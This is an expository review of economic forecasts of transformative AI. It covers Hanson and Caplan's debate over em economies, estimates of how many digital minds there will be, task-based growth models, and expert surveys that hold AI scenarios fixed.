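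An earlier and more formal model produced slower growth. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* assumes that computer prices halve every two years and that investors can buy machine workers like any other computer. The model economy grows by 4.3% a year without machine workers and by 45% a year with them, which doubles its size every 18 months. If people insist on human service in some jobs, so that human labour's exponent in the production equation falls from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero, the doubling time becomes 27 months.

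The result is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows precisely. Raising the exponents on all inputs by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. In a variant where technology improves with experience, lowering human labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth accelerates without limit. Hanson avoided this variant in the rest of the paper because he wanted conservative estimates.

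The same paper cited Hanson's earlier forecast from historical trends, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every one or two years. He warned that the uncertainty was large. That date has passed, and the world economy still takes decades to double. This is some evidence against extrapolating from past eras, but it barely tests the model of machine workers, which describes what happens once they are cheap.

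### What Caplan disputed

Caplan listed ten objections in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. One was that Hanson claims to avoid the question of whether ems are conscious but writes as if they were people. As evidence, Caplan argued in a summary on Econlib (2016) that a neutral author would have given biological humans about half of the book, and he estimated that Hanson gave them about 2%.

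Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that social science has no readable vocabulary for machines that behave like people, and that very little happens to humans during an era that lasts only a year or two. Caplan found the second claim bizarre, because in Hanson's own scenario humans become fabulously rich almost overnight. He wanted to know how many children they would have, and what would happen to their religion and politics. This part of the dispute was mainly about whose future is worth describing, which no forecast could settle.

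Hanson assumes that ems would behave much as humans do, but he also says that firms would copy only a tiny selection of humans. Caplan asked why firms would not choose the most robot-like, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", and treat them as slaves. If they did, most of the book's social detail would be wrong. Hanson answered that humans have varied a great deal in how much they work and obey without becoming unrecognisable. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today.

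Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about whether terror makes people productive. Hanson argued that pain motivates only routine physical work, and that ems would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive. Caplan pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution, could not leave, and delivered a bomb quickly. Hanson then read about the economics of slavery and said he still saw no reason to expect all ems to be slaves. He added that the earliest scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or be killed against their will.

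Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expected zoning, other regulation, natural resources and location to hold growth back, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate, to about the 6% in the table's first row. Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and to industry. In his view, such obstacles delay the start of a new era, but once a city or nation could dominate the world by removing them, some city or nation would do so.

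Caplan replied on Econlib that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome an accelerating series of obstacles. At that rate, the economy would be about 17 million times its original size after two years. Caplan could accept a 1% chance of ems within a century, but he called a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling generous, even if ems arrived. Hanson used monthly doubling as his working estimate. The two therefore disagreed about how likely ems were, but they disagreed much more about how fast the economy would grow if ems arrived.

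Output stays proportional to capital only if the economy can produce more of everything it needs. If land accounts for a tenth of output and nobody can make more of it, an economy with *c* = 0.1 that starts out growing at 49% a year would slow to about 22% by the time its capital had grown a thousandfold. That is a substantial slowdown, but much smaller than Caplan's argument requires. He needs a bottleneck that the economy can hardly work around, such as a regulator whose approval everything depends on. It would have been useful to ask next which inputs are like that. Instead, the two men mostly argued about monthly doubling, although even 22% growth would have been astonishing by Caplan's standards.

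### Five random pages

Caplan said that if ems were docile slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. Hanson thought that most of the book did not depend on their docility and challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan used a random number generator to pick the pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and published his comments in *Hanson's Predictions*.

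Caplan agreed that an em economy would replace inefficient firms faster than ours does (p. 189), but took "much faster" growth to mean a few more percentage points a year. Hanson predicts that ems would live in a few enormous cities because virtual meetings would reduce congestion (p. 216). Caplan objected that telecommuting had so far done little to reduce it. Hanson also expects the human share of wealth to shrink because humans invest badly (p. 336). Caplan thought humans would keep all of it, since they would own the ems, who would own nothing. He marked several other claims "very vague, but ok".

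Caplan concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson went through the same comments and put the figure at 63%, about half of it due to Caplan's view that ems would be robot-like. That leaves roughly 30% of the claims wrong for other reasons. But the two had not agreed on what counted as one claim or whether a vague claim should count as correct, and the only judge was one of the people in the dispute.

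The drop from 90% to 80% is the only change either man reported, and it is hard to distinguish from noise. Neither changed his view on growth or slavery during the 2016 exchange. They did narrow down where they disagreed, learning that a single premise, the ems' docility, was responsible for about half of the errors Caplan found.

### Changing the premises

Sandberg proposed a more systematic test, in which the analyst varies the baseline's assumptions within a plausible range to see which conclusions still hold. The analyst then looks for the smallest change that would transform the outcome, such as making em lives precious or slowing the pace of change. Sandberg also warned that specialists dispute many of the elements Hanson presents as uncontroversial, but thought the economic argument fairly robust to sociological detail.

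The copyable-worker model partly supports this. An em counts as one worker in *L* whether it is cheerful or miserable, free or enslaved. Whether Hanson or Caplan is right about docility affects the growth rate only through how much ems produce and what their owners do with the income. The growth rate depends heavily on the cost of a worker, the share of income saved, and whether anyone limits copying. An effective worldwide cap on copying would make *L* fixed again, and growth would slow as it does with human workers.

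Hanson considers such a cap possible but unlikely. It would require strong surveillance, and a partial cap would favour those best able to evade it. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes futures in which unrestrained competition among intelligent beings, including uploaded minds, gradually eliminates everything humans value, possibly even consciousness. Hanson's ems escape this because nobody can redesign them much, so competition can only select among human minds. Bostrom does not assume that limit. He concludes that in some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy, which he does not rule out.

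In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related ems whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Hanson's clans, each made up of all the copies of one person, have some of this loyalty, since their members accept that a copy may end after a few hours' work. But his clans still compete in markets, while Shulman thought such tightly coordinated groups might override human values or help solve global coordination problems. If Shulman is right, the copying that drives wages down in Hanson's scenario could also create organisations able to restrict copying.

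### Counting minds instead of modelling growth

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) tried to estimate the number of future digital minds without describing a whole society. He defines a digital mind by visible traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality, an ability to learn and flexible intelligence. Unlike Caviola and Saad's definition, this does not require subjective experience. A program that gives clever answers but has no lasting goals or personality barely qualifies.

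One of Shiller's two methods starts from demand for possible uses of digital minds, including virtual friends, tutors, robot pets, office workers, military drones and the inhabitants of simulated worlds. For each use, Shiller estimates when a workable product will appear, how many customers it could have and how quickly they will adopt it. Adding up the medians gives about 5 million digital minds in 2030, 250 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. The mean for 2050 is much higher, at 12 billion, because a few unlikely futures contain vast numbers of digital researchers, employees or simulated people. The 1.3 billion figure is probably somewhat low, because the sum of the medians usually falls below the median of the total when estimates are this lopsided.

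The other method estimates the number of digital minds from the supply of hardware. Shiller projects the world's stock of AI chips, assumes that between 0.001% and 10% of its capacity runs digital minds, and divides that capacity by the computation one mind needs. One mind might need 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for a human brain, or about 10^12, enough to run a small language model. With a mid-range projection of chips, 0.01% of capacity and the lower computing requirement, the estimate is about 2.3 billion minds in 2050.

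That is close to the demand-based estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence because the fraction is a guess. If the fraction were 0.1%, the estimate would be 23 billion. The most pessimistic assumptions give about 1,000 digital minds in 2050, and the most optimistic give more than 200 trillion. Shiller considers the low end very unlikely in terms of chip supply, since it requires that chip-making never improves or expands. There could still be few digital minds if people preferred tools without personalities.

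For that reason, the number of digital minds might not track the rate of economic growth. If specialised software performed most tasks, an economy could grow as fast as Hanson's with very few digital minds in it. And a billion virtual friends might hardly affect growth. Shiller's median depends mostly on how many people there are and how much company and help they want, whereas Hanson's population keeps growing as long as another worker can pay for its hardware. Shiller also considers AI agents that pursue their own goals, and notes that without regulation some might reproduce and become very numerous, but the demand model leaves that possibility out.

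## Growth models that turn assumptions about AI into economic outcomes

Hanson and Caplan never settled how far scarce land, permits and materials would hold back an economy of copied workers. Growth economists commonly estimate such limits by dividing all work into tasks, assuming machines take over some of them, and calculating how much the remaining tasks restrict total output. Applied to AI, this method has produced results ranging from an increase of less than a tenth of a percentage point in annual productivity growth to growth that heads towards infinity within six years.

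### Bottlenecks and the elasticity of substitution

Suppose a building firm spends 30 of every 100 working hours in the office and 70 on site. AI then does the office work for free, and the office staff move to the site. If every house still needs the same site work, output per worker rises by a factor of 100/70, or 1.43. But the firm may be able to use unlimited office work to save some site work, for example by planning deliveries so that nobody waits for materials. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one task can replace another in this way. At σ = 0 no replacement is possible, while above 1 enough of the free task could replace the others entirely.

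Between 0 and 1, if a share *s* of all tasks becomes free and workers move to the rest, output per worker rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

This assumes that labour is the only input and that all tasks start equally important. With *s* = 0.3, the factor is 2.04 at σ = 0.5 and 1.56 at σ = 0.2. If the office staff stayed at home instead of moving to the site, the factors would be only 1.43 and 1.09, so much of the gain depends on displaced workers finding other work.

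| Share of tasks that becomes free | Output per worker, σ = 0.2 | Output per worker, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | × 1.56 | × 2.04 |
| 60% | × 3.1 | × 6.25 |
| 90% | × 18 | × 100 |
| 99% | × 316 | × 10,000 |

Both numbers matter, but the share matters more as it approaches 100%. At σ = 0.5, making the first 90% of tasks free multiplies output by 100, and making nine-tenths of the remaining tasks free multiplies it by 100 again. For any share below 100%, the gain happens only once, and after that output per worker grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks. This is why Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that limit what the others can produce.

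### From beliefs about AI to GDP in 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a task model to work out what different beliefs about AI imply for the US economy up to 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude. It describes modest, substantial and extreme scenarios but does not assign probabilities to them.

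The first inputs are beliefs about what share of the economy's tasks AI can affect and how often people use it for them. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks in 2030 and people use it for those tasks 40% of the time, so it plays a part in 12% of all work. The next input is how much AI raises productivity in that work, which is about 57% in this scenario, or 0.45 in logarithms.

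Firms then give each task to a worker or to capital, whichever is cheaper. AI can make the worker faster, or it can do the task alone, which counts as work done by capital. In the substantial scenario, AI works alone three-quarters of the time, and for every four tasks it takes over, one new task appears for people.

To a good approximation, the gain in productivity is the product of these beliefs and labour's 60% share of income:

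0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

That is a gain of about 3%, but GDP ends up 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI. Most of the difference comes from investment. Automated work needs computers and other equipment, so the return on capital rises and investors supply 14% more of it.

The last part of the model covers people who lose their jobs. Cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, employ 62% of workers and are the only occupations exposed to AI. When firms need fewer cognitive workers, wages in these occupations fall slowly. Each year they close half of the gap between the current wage and the wage at which everyone would keep a job. Firms lay off the workers they do not need at the current wage. The unemployed look for work everywhere, but their search is much less effective outside their old group of occupations.

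Korinek and colleagues estimate from US data on people who found jobs between 2010 and 2019 that searching for work outside a worker's old occupational group is normally 17% as effective as searching within it. They lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one. A manager who wants to become an electrician has to retrain, and might be competing with many other displaced managers for jobs that do not exist yet.

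| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs about 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it on them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
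| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their 45% share of the larger economy is worth about as much as a 60% share of the smaller one. Nearly all the additional income goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Workers in other occupations gain because AI cannot do their jobs and demand for their work is higher in the richer economy.

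The results also depend on two numbers that are the same in every scenario. One is how quickly wages adjust. If cognitive wages in the extreme scenario fell immediately, they would end up 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages took seven years to close half the gap, they would be 3% higher than without AI, and 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. So two people who agreed completely about AI could still disagree about its effects, with one predicting a collapse in wages and the other mass unemployment.

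The other number is how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the price of renting capital rises by 1%, investors supply 3% more of it. If investors supplied only 1% more, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured this number.

As an AI company, Anthropic has an interest in how people imagine the effects of AI, and some of the model's starting values come from data on the use of Claude. Sceptical readers can replace those values with their own beliefs in an interactive version of the model, *What will our economic future look like?* They cannot add what the model leaves out, including capable robots, recessions, government responses and catastrophes. The outside economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about the scenarios. Some thought the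 extreme one was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

### The public's answers

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 to see what ordinary people's beliefs would imply. The survey asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a professional, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, how often it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. Each respondent considered either 2027 or 2030, and only the 2030 answers went into the model.

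Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The median GDP gain was 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the gains ranged from 3% to 19%. By Anthropic's count, around 10% of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

The model converted the respondents' answers into a GDP gain, which none of them had forecast themselves, and the result depends heavily on the conversion. To estimate how much AI could do, Korinek and colleagues counted how many of the eight tasks each respondent expected AI to master, giving a Nobel-level discovery the same weight as routine emails. The median respondent expected AI to master six, which the model treats as 44% of the economy's tasks. But when asked about their own jobs, the median respondent in a cognitive occupation said AI would be able to do tasks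 taking up 27% of their working hours, while the estimate based on the eight tasks was 71% of cognitive work. Using the lower figure would reduce AI's reach to about 17% of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario.

The question about time savings also covered only *today's* AI, so anyone who expects it to improve could not say so there. The runs kept the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey did not cover, such as the number of new tasks. The exercise shows that people's beliefs about AI differ enough to imply very different economies, but it means little that the median is close to one scenario.

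### Small and large estimates from the same formula

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who co-wrote the work on lasting disagreement described earlier, expects much less from AI. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports his 2024 estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the empirical choices behind this estimate and estimated 0.7 points instead.

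Acemoglu's method relies on Hulten's theorem. In an efficient economy, a small cost saving in one task raises overall productivity by the saving times the task's share of spending. If a task that accounts for 2% of spending becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2%. The calculation for the substantial scenario above applies the theorem to all the tasks that AI affects.

A gain of less than 0.1 percentage points a year adds up to less than 1% over a decade. The multiplication gives a gain that small if, for instance, people use AI for 5% of all work and it makes that work about a third more productive. The modest scenario's inputs give about 0.7% by 2030, and the substantial scenario's give more than four times as much. Anyone defending one estimate against another has to argue about how much AI can do, how often people will use it or how much it helps.

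Bottlenecks matter little in this dispute. Hulten's theorem leaves out the elasticity σ, but including it only lowers the substantial scenario's productivity gain from 3.2% to 2.9%. Over a few years, with AI doing a small part of all work, people have plenty of other tasks to move to. The elasticity matters much more once AI does most of the work.

### Whether any tasks stay with people

Korinek had modelled that later stage with Donghyun Suh, in a study he summarises in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. They compare gradual automation at the pace of recent decades with two scenarios in which AI can do all human work after 5 or 20 years. Gradual automation brings steady growth and rising wages. In the other two scenarios, output rises more than tenfold and wages collapse.

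Projected wages outside the office depend on whether machines are assumed to be capable of physical work. In the 2026 model, AI can do only cognitive work, so electricians and nurses become scarcer relative to everything else, and their pay rises by a third in the extreme scenario. In Korinek and Suh's transformative scenarios, machines can eventually do those jobs too, and no human skill stays scarce. Two people who disagree about wages in the 2040s may therefore be disagreeing about what robots will be able to do.

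Jones and Tonetti let machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas, and assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ well below 1). If automation continues at the pace of US private business since the 1950s, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back output.

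The model has already helped one critic say what they disagree with. After hearing Jones speak, the blogger Bayesian Investor found much of the talk sensible but expected much faster growth (*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026). Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30%. The post attributes the gap to earlier automation and to disagreement about how far bottlenecks will constrain growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) similarly traces most of the wider dispute to weak links. Neither post reports that anyone changed their forecast as a result.

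### Investment and research that feed on themselves

The models discussed so far take the pace of AI improvement from the user's assumptions or from past trends. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which Ege Erdil helped develop, that pace depends on investment. Spending on chips and research increases the computing power available to AI, more computing power automates more tasks, and automation raises output. Part of that output then pays for more chips and research, so growth can accelerate.

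Someone who doubts that AI will soon do most work can lower its reach in the Anthropic model. In GATE, they have to give a reason, such as a higher computing requirement for full automation, tighter physical limits on hardware or a higher cost of building factories quickly. They would still have to accept GATE's other simplifications. A single planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise the long-run value of consumption, and in the basic version this planner knows how AI will develop. GATE also ignores both shortages of training data and productivity growth unrelated to AI.

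*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies another feedback loop, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. Research in one sector also makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research. But new ideas become harder to find. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effect of these loops outweighs the diminishing returns.

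A rough calculation shows why several loops may succeed where one would fail. By the estimate that Korinek and colleagues use, an economy whose technology has become twice as good needs about 7.3 times as much research to keep improving at the same rate. If the better technology doubles the economy, and with it the research budget, that is not nearly enough, and progress slows. Now suppose AI does the research, and the same advance also makes its software twice as efficient and its chips twice as fast. Research effort then rises eightfold, and progress speeds up. (The doublings are illustrative, and ideas in software may run out at a different rate from ideas in the rest of the economy.)

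Davidson and colleagues' simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. It reaches a singularity within six years, meaning growth becomes infinite in the equations. Infinite growth is impossible in a real economy, so the equations must stop being accurate before that point, but they do not show when. Bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if further tasks are automated fast enough. Jones and Tonetti find that bottlenecks make any acceleration slow, so the two papers differ mainly on how quickly growth would accelerate.

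The contrast with the Anthropic model is even greater, although Korinek co-wrote both papers. In the extreme scenario, AI's effect on research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Research receives a share of GDP, so when GDP is a third larger, research is too, but the resulting ideas take decades to build up. More importantly, new ideas in this model never make AI more capable. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out an explosion, and say that any gains from self-improving AI are already included in the capabilities the user enters. A user who expects an intelligence explosion can therefore enter its consequences but can't use the model to test whether it would happen.

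Explosive growth does not necessarily depend on research. In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) distinguished machines that reproduce themselves from machines that improve themselves. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, for the same reason as in the model of copyable workers. Automating research alone might not be enough. A sceptic who shows that AI research will run into diminishing returns still has to explain why machines could not build and run more machines.

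### Which inputs present data can inform

Several of the Anthropic model's inputs describe things people can measure now. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, according to a Census Bureau survey. Firms that use AI do so for only some of their work, so Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 people used it for 10% of the work it could affect. They draw on records of conversations with Claude for the share of AI use that replaces a worker. About half of the conversations in its chat service look like automation, as do about three-quarters of those that come through other companies' software.

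These inputs should differ between the scenarios before GDP does. Korinek and colleagues expect almost all of the difference in outcomes to come after 2027. But on the curves they use, the share of all work done with AI rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 2% at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% in the extreme one. In *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast capabilities, use and productivity were rising.

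Even measurable inputs can be hard to agree on. The scenarios start with productivity gains of 35–57%, in line with workplace trials and results at leading firms, but an estimate based on conversations with Claude implies that AI makes people about five times as productive. Estimates of labour's share of income also differ. The model starts from the conventional 60%, while Axios reports a record low of 53% for the second quarter of 2026. Comparing *changes* in the model's share with changes in the official series would make more sense than looking for the date when the share falls to 56%.

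The elasticity of substitution is harder to measure. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, but other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Jones and Tonetti rely on longer historical records and calculate that US private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had taken over no further tasks. But no statistical agency records which tasks firms automated each year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". Even a perfect record would cover only the tasks that machines have already taken over, and the remaining ones may be easier or harder to work around.

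Some inputs have no relevant precedent. No country has seen a fifth of its office jobs disappear within four years, so the figures of 8% and 4% for how well displaced workers search outside their old occupations are largely guesses. There is also no precedent for research done mostly by AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two measurements that economists still need: whether the economic feedback loops are strong enough to keep progress accelerating, and how much additional research achieves when the economy is no longer growing at a steady rate, unlike in most of the existing data.

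Models cannot fill these gaps, so people use their judgement. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, with about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for producing more chips. The article draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors, for how strong the feedback loops must be, but the percentages are guesses about whether they are that strong.

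## Surveys that hold the scenario fixed

Two economists who forecast different growth rates for the late 2040s may expect different AI systems, or may expect the same systems to affect the economy differently. A researcher can find out which by asking both to assume the same AI progress and forecast again. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* with 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public.

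They collected the answers between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants took about eight hours on average, and the economists and AI specialists earned $100 an hour. Each participant forecast growth, employment and inequality, both overall and assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In most of the analysis, the company employees and policy researchers form one group of 52 "AI experts".

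### Three versions of 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, not how widely people use it. AI counts as able to do a task only if a system can do it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

In the slow scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all programming jobs that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days, and a household robot can fix the plumbing while it does the dishes.

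Participants estimated how likely each scenario was to be the most popular choice of an expert panel looking back from the end of 2030. On average, economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. The averages for rapid progress were similar in the other groups, from 13% among superforecasters to 18% among the public. Individuals differed much more than the group averages did. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

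The table shows the median forecasts. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Annual growth, 2025–2029** | | | | |
| Overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| **Annual growth, 2045–2049** | | | | |
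| Overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| **Labour force participation, 2050** | | | | |
| Overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Rapid progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| **Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2050** | | | | |
| Overall | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
| Rapid progress | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

No group's median was close to explosive growth, even for a world in which AI outperforms most people at most work. The economists' 3.5% is below the US average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. They wrote that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that they expected shortages of energy and chips as well as an ageing population.

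In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth is 15.4% in 2030, although the AI is no more capable than in the rapid scenario. The extreme scenario specifies that people use AI for most of the work it can do, whereas Karger and colleagues left forecasters to judge this. The forecasters' judgements varied widely. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 62% of US working hours in 2050, and the median superforecaster expected 33%.

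The groups' forecasts were further apart when they assumed rapid progress. For growth in the late 2040s, the medians of economists and AI experts differed by 0.5 percentage points overall and by 1.8 points under rapid progress. The AI experts also disagreed more among themselves. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 2.1% to 5.5% overall, and from 3.1% to 10% under rapid progress. This widening follows from the algebra of conditional forecasts when people agree about ordinary futures and disagree about an unusual one.

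### Splitting up the variance

Karger and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement about AI progress itself. For the main outcomes, participants had given low, middle and high estimates, both overall and for rapid progress. From these, the researchers worked out two full ranges of possible outcomes for each person, one for rapid progress and one for slow and moderate progress combined.

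The calculation works like a lottery with three draws. The first draw picks a scenario, using the economists' average probabilities. The second picks an economist, with better odds for those who thought that scenario likely. The third picks a growth rate from the range that this economist considered possible in that scenario. Over many rounds, the growth rates vary for the reasons listed in the table. The table gives the economists' results for growth up to 2030. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

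| Source of variance | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty within a scenario | An economist would be unsure about growth even if they knew how AI would progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | Economists expect different growth from the same AI progress | 16.1% |
| Individual uncertainty between scenarios | An economist does not know how AI will progress and expects growth to depend on it | 4.9% |
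| Disagreement between scenarios | Economists give rapid progress different probabilities | 0.3% |

Total disagreement accounts for 16.4% of the variance, and disagreement within scenarios accounts for 16.1 of those points. So about 98% of the disagreement remains when everyone assumes the same scenario. The proportion was at least 95% in every group and for every outcome that Karger and colleagues analysed.

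Most of the variance comes from people's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. If the economists had all agreed, about 84% of the variance in their growth forecasts would have remained. Disagreement has a larger share in long-run forecasts about work. For labour force participation in 2050, within-scenario disagreement accounts for 39.7% of the variance among economists and 61.7% among AI experts, for whom it exceeds the share from their own uncertainty.

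The method does not always produce this result. Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters who both expect growth of about 2% without rapid progress. With rapid progress, one expects 6% and the other 8%, and they put its probability at 10% and 40%. Disagreement about the scenario's probability accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement within scenarios accounts for only 3%.

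Real economists expect rapid progress to change much less than this pair does, adding only about one percentage point to their growth forecasts up to 2030. A quarter of them put its probability below about 7%, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. That 13-point difference in probability, multiplied by one point of growth, changes the overall forecast by just 0.13 points. The middle half of the economists' forecasts *under* rapid progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

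The probability of rapid progress would affect forecasts much more among people who expected it to transform the economy. If it raised growth from 2% to 15%, as forecaster B believed in the earlier example, the same difference in probability would change the forecast by 1.7 points. Few economists in the survey held such views. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, so that a few outliers would not dominate the variance. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s under rapid progress. We can therefore learn little from the analysis about a dispute between someone who expects 3% growth and someone who expects 30%.

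### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

The economist Tom Cunningham had come to the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). He compared published forecasts and wrote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters broadly agree on how quickly people would adopt a given AI system and how well it could replace human work. Their forecasts differ because they imagine different systems.

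The published forecasts that interested Cunningham have a much wider range than the survey answers. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. The forecasters at the two extremes may well be picturing different technologies, so Cunningham could be right about them even if economists who answer surveys disagree mainly about economics.

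The medians are better evidence against Cunningham's claim than the variance shares. Telling economists to assume systems that outperform most people raised their median growth forecast for the late 2040s by one percentage point. If they were cautious only because they doubted that AI would advance, their forecasts under that assumption should have been very high. Economists who considered rapid progress more likely also expected about the same growth under it up to 2030 as their colleagues did, with a median of 3.3% against 3.5%.

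Among participants who had read the same description of rapid AI progress, those who expected fast growth also tended to expect far fewer people to work. Karger and colleagues separated those who forecast growth of at least 5% up to 2030 in that scenario from everyone else. The economists in the fast-growth group gave a median forecast of 47% for labour force participation in 2050, compared with 58% for the other economists. For superforecasters, the medians were 30% and 59%, although only ten of them were in the fast-growth group.

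Some of the disagreement, however, has little to do with powerful AI. Karger and colleagues attribute the overall disagreement mainly to different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable systems. But in their results, the slow and moderate scenarios account for about two-thirds of the economists' within-scenario disagreement about growth up to 2030, and about four-fifths of that about participation in 2050. Economists who expect only modest AI progress can still disagree about trade wars, immigration and how late people will retire, and a better AI scenario would not resolve those disagreements.

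### How far to trust the split

Each scenario combines many abilities, from writing novels to plumbing, and participants had to choose the best overall match. Two people could therefore both assume rapid progress but imagine AI with different abilities. The calculation would then count their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and think the effect was small. In the written explanations, people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

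The dates create a similar problem. The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers the five years up to the *beginning* of 2030, so much of the economic effect would come after that period. The second forecast starts in 2045, and the scenarios don't specify what happens to AI in the intervening years. Within the instructions, one economist might assume that progress stops in 2031, and another that AI keeps improving until it far exceeds human ability. Some of the disagreement within each scenario about the late 2040s is therefore probably still about AI, as Cunningham would expect.

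Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides disagreement about which of them will happen. This matters less, because economists' median growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points up to 2030. A rough calculation suggests that disagreement about which will happen accounts for about a tenth of the apparent disagreement within the combined scenario.

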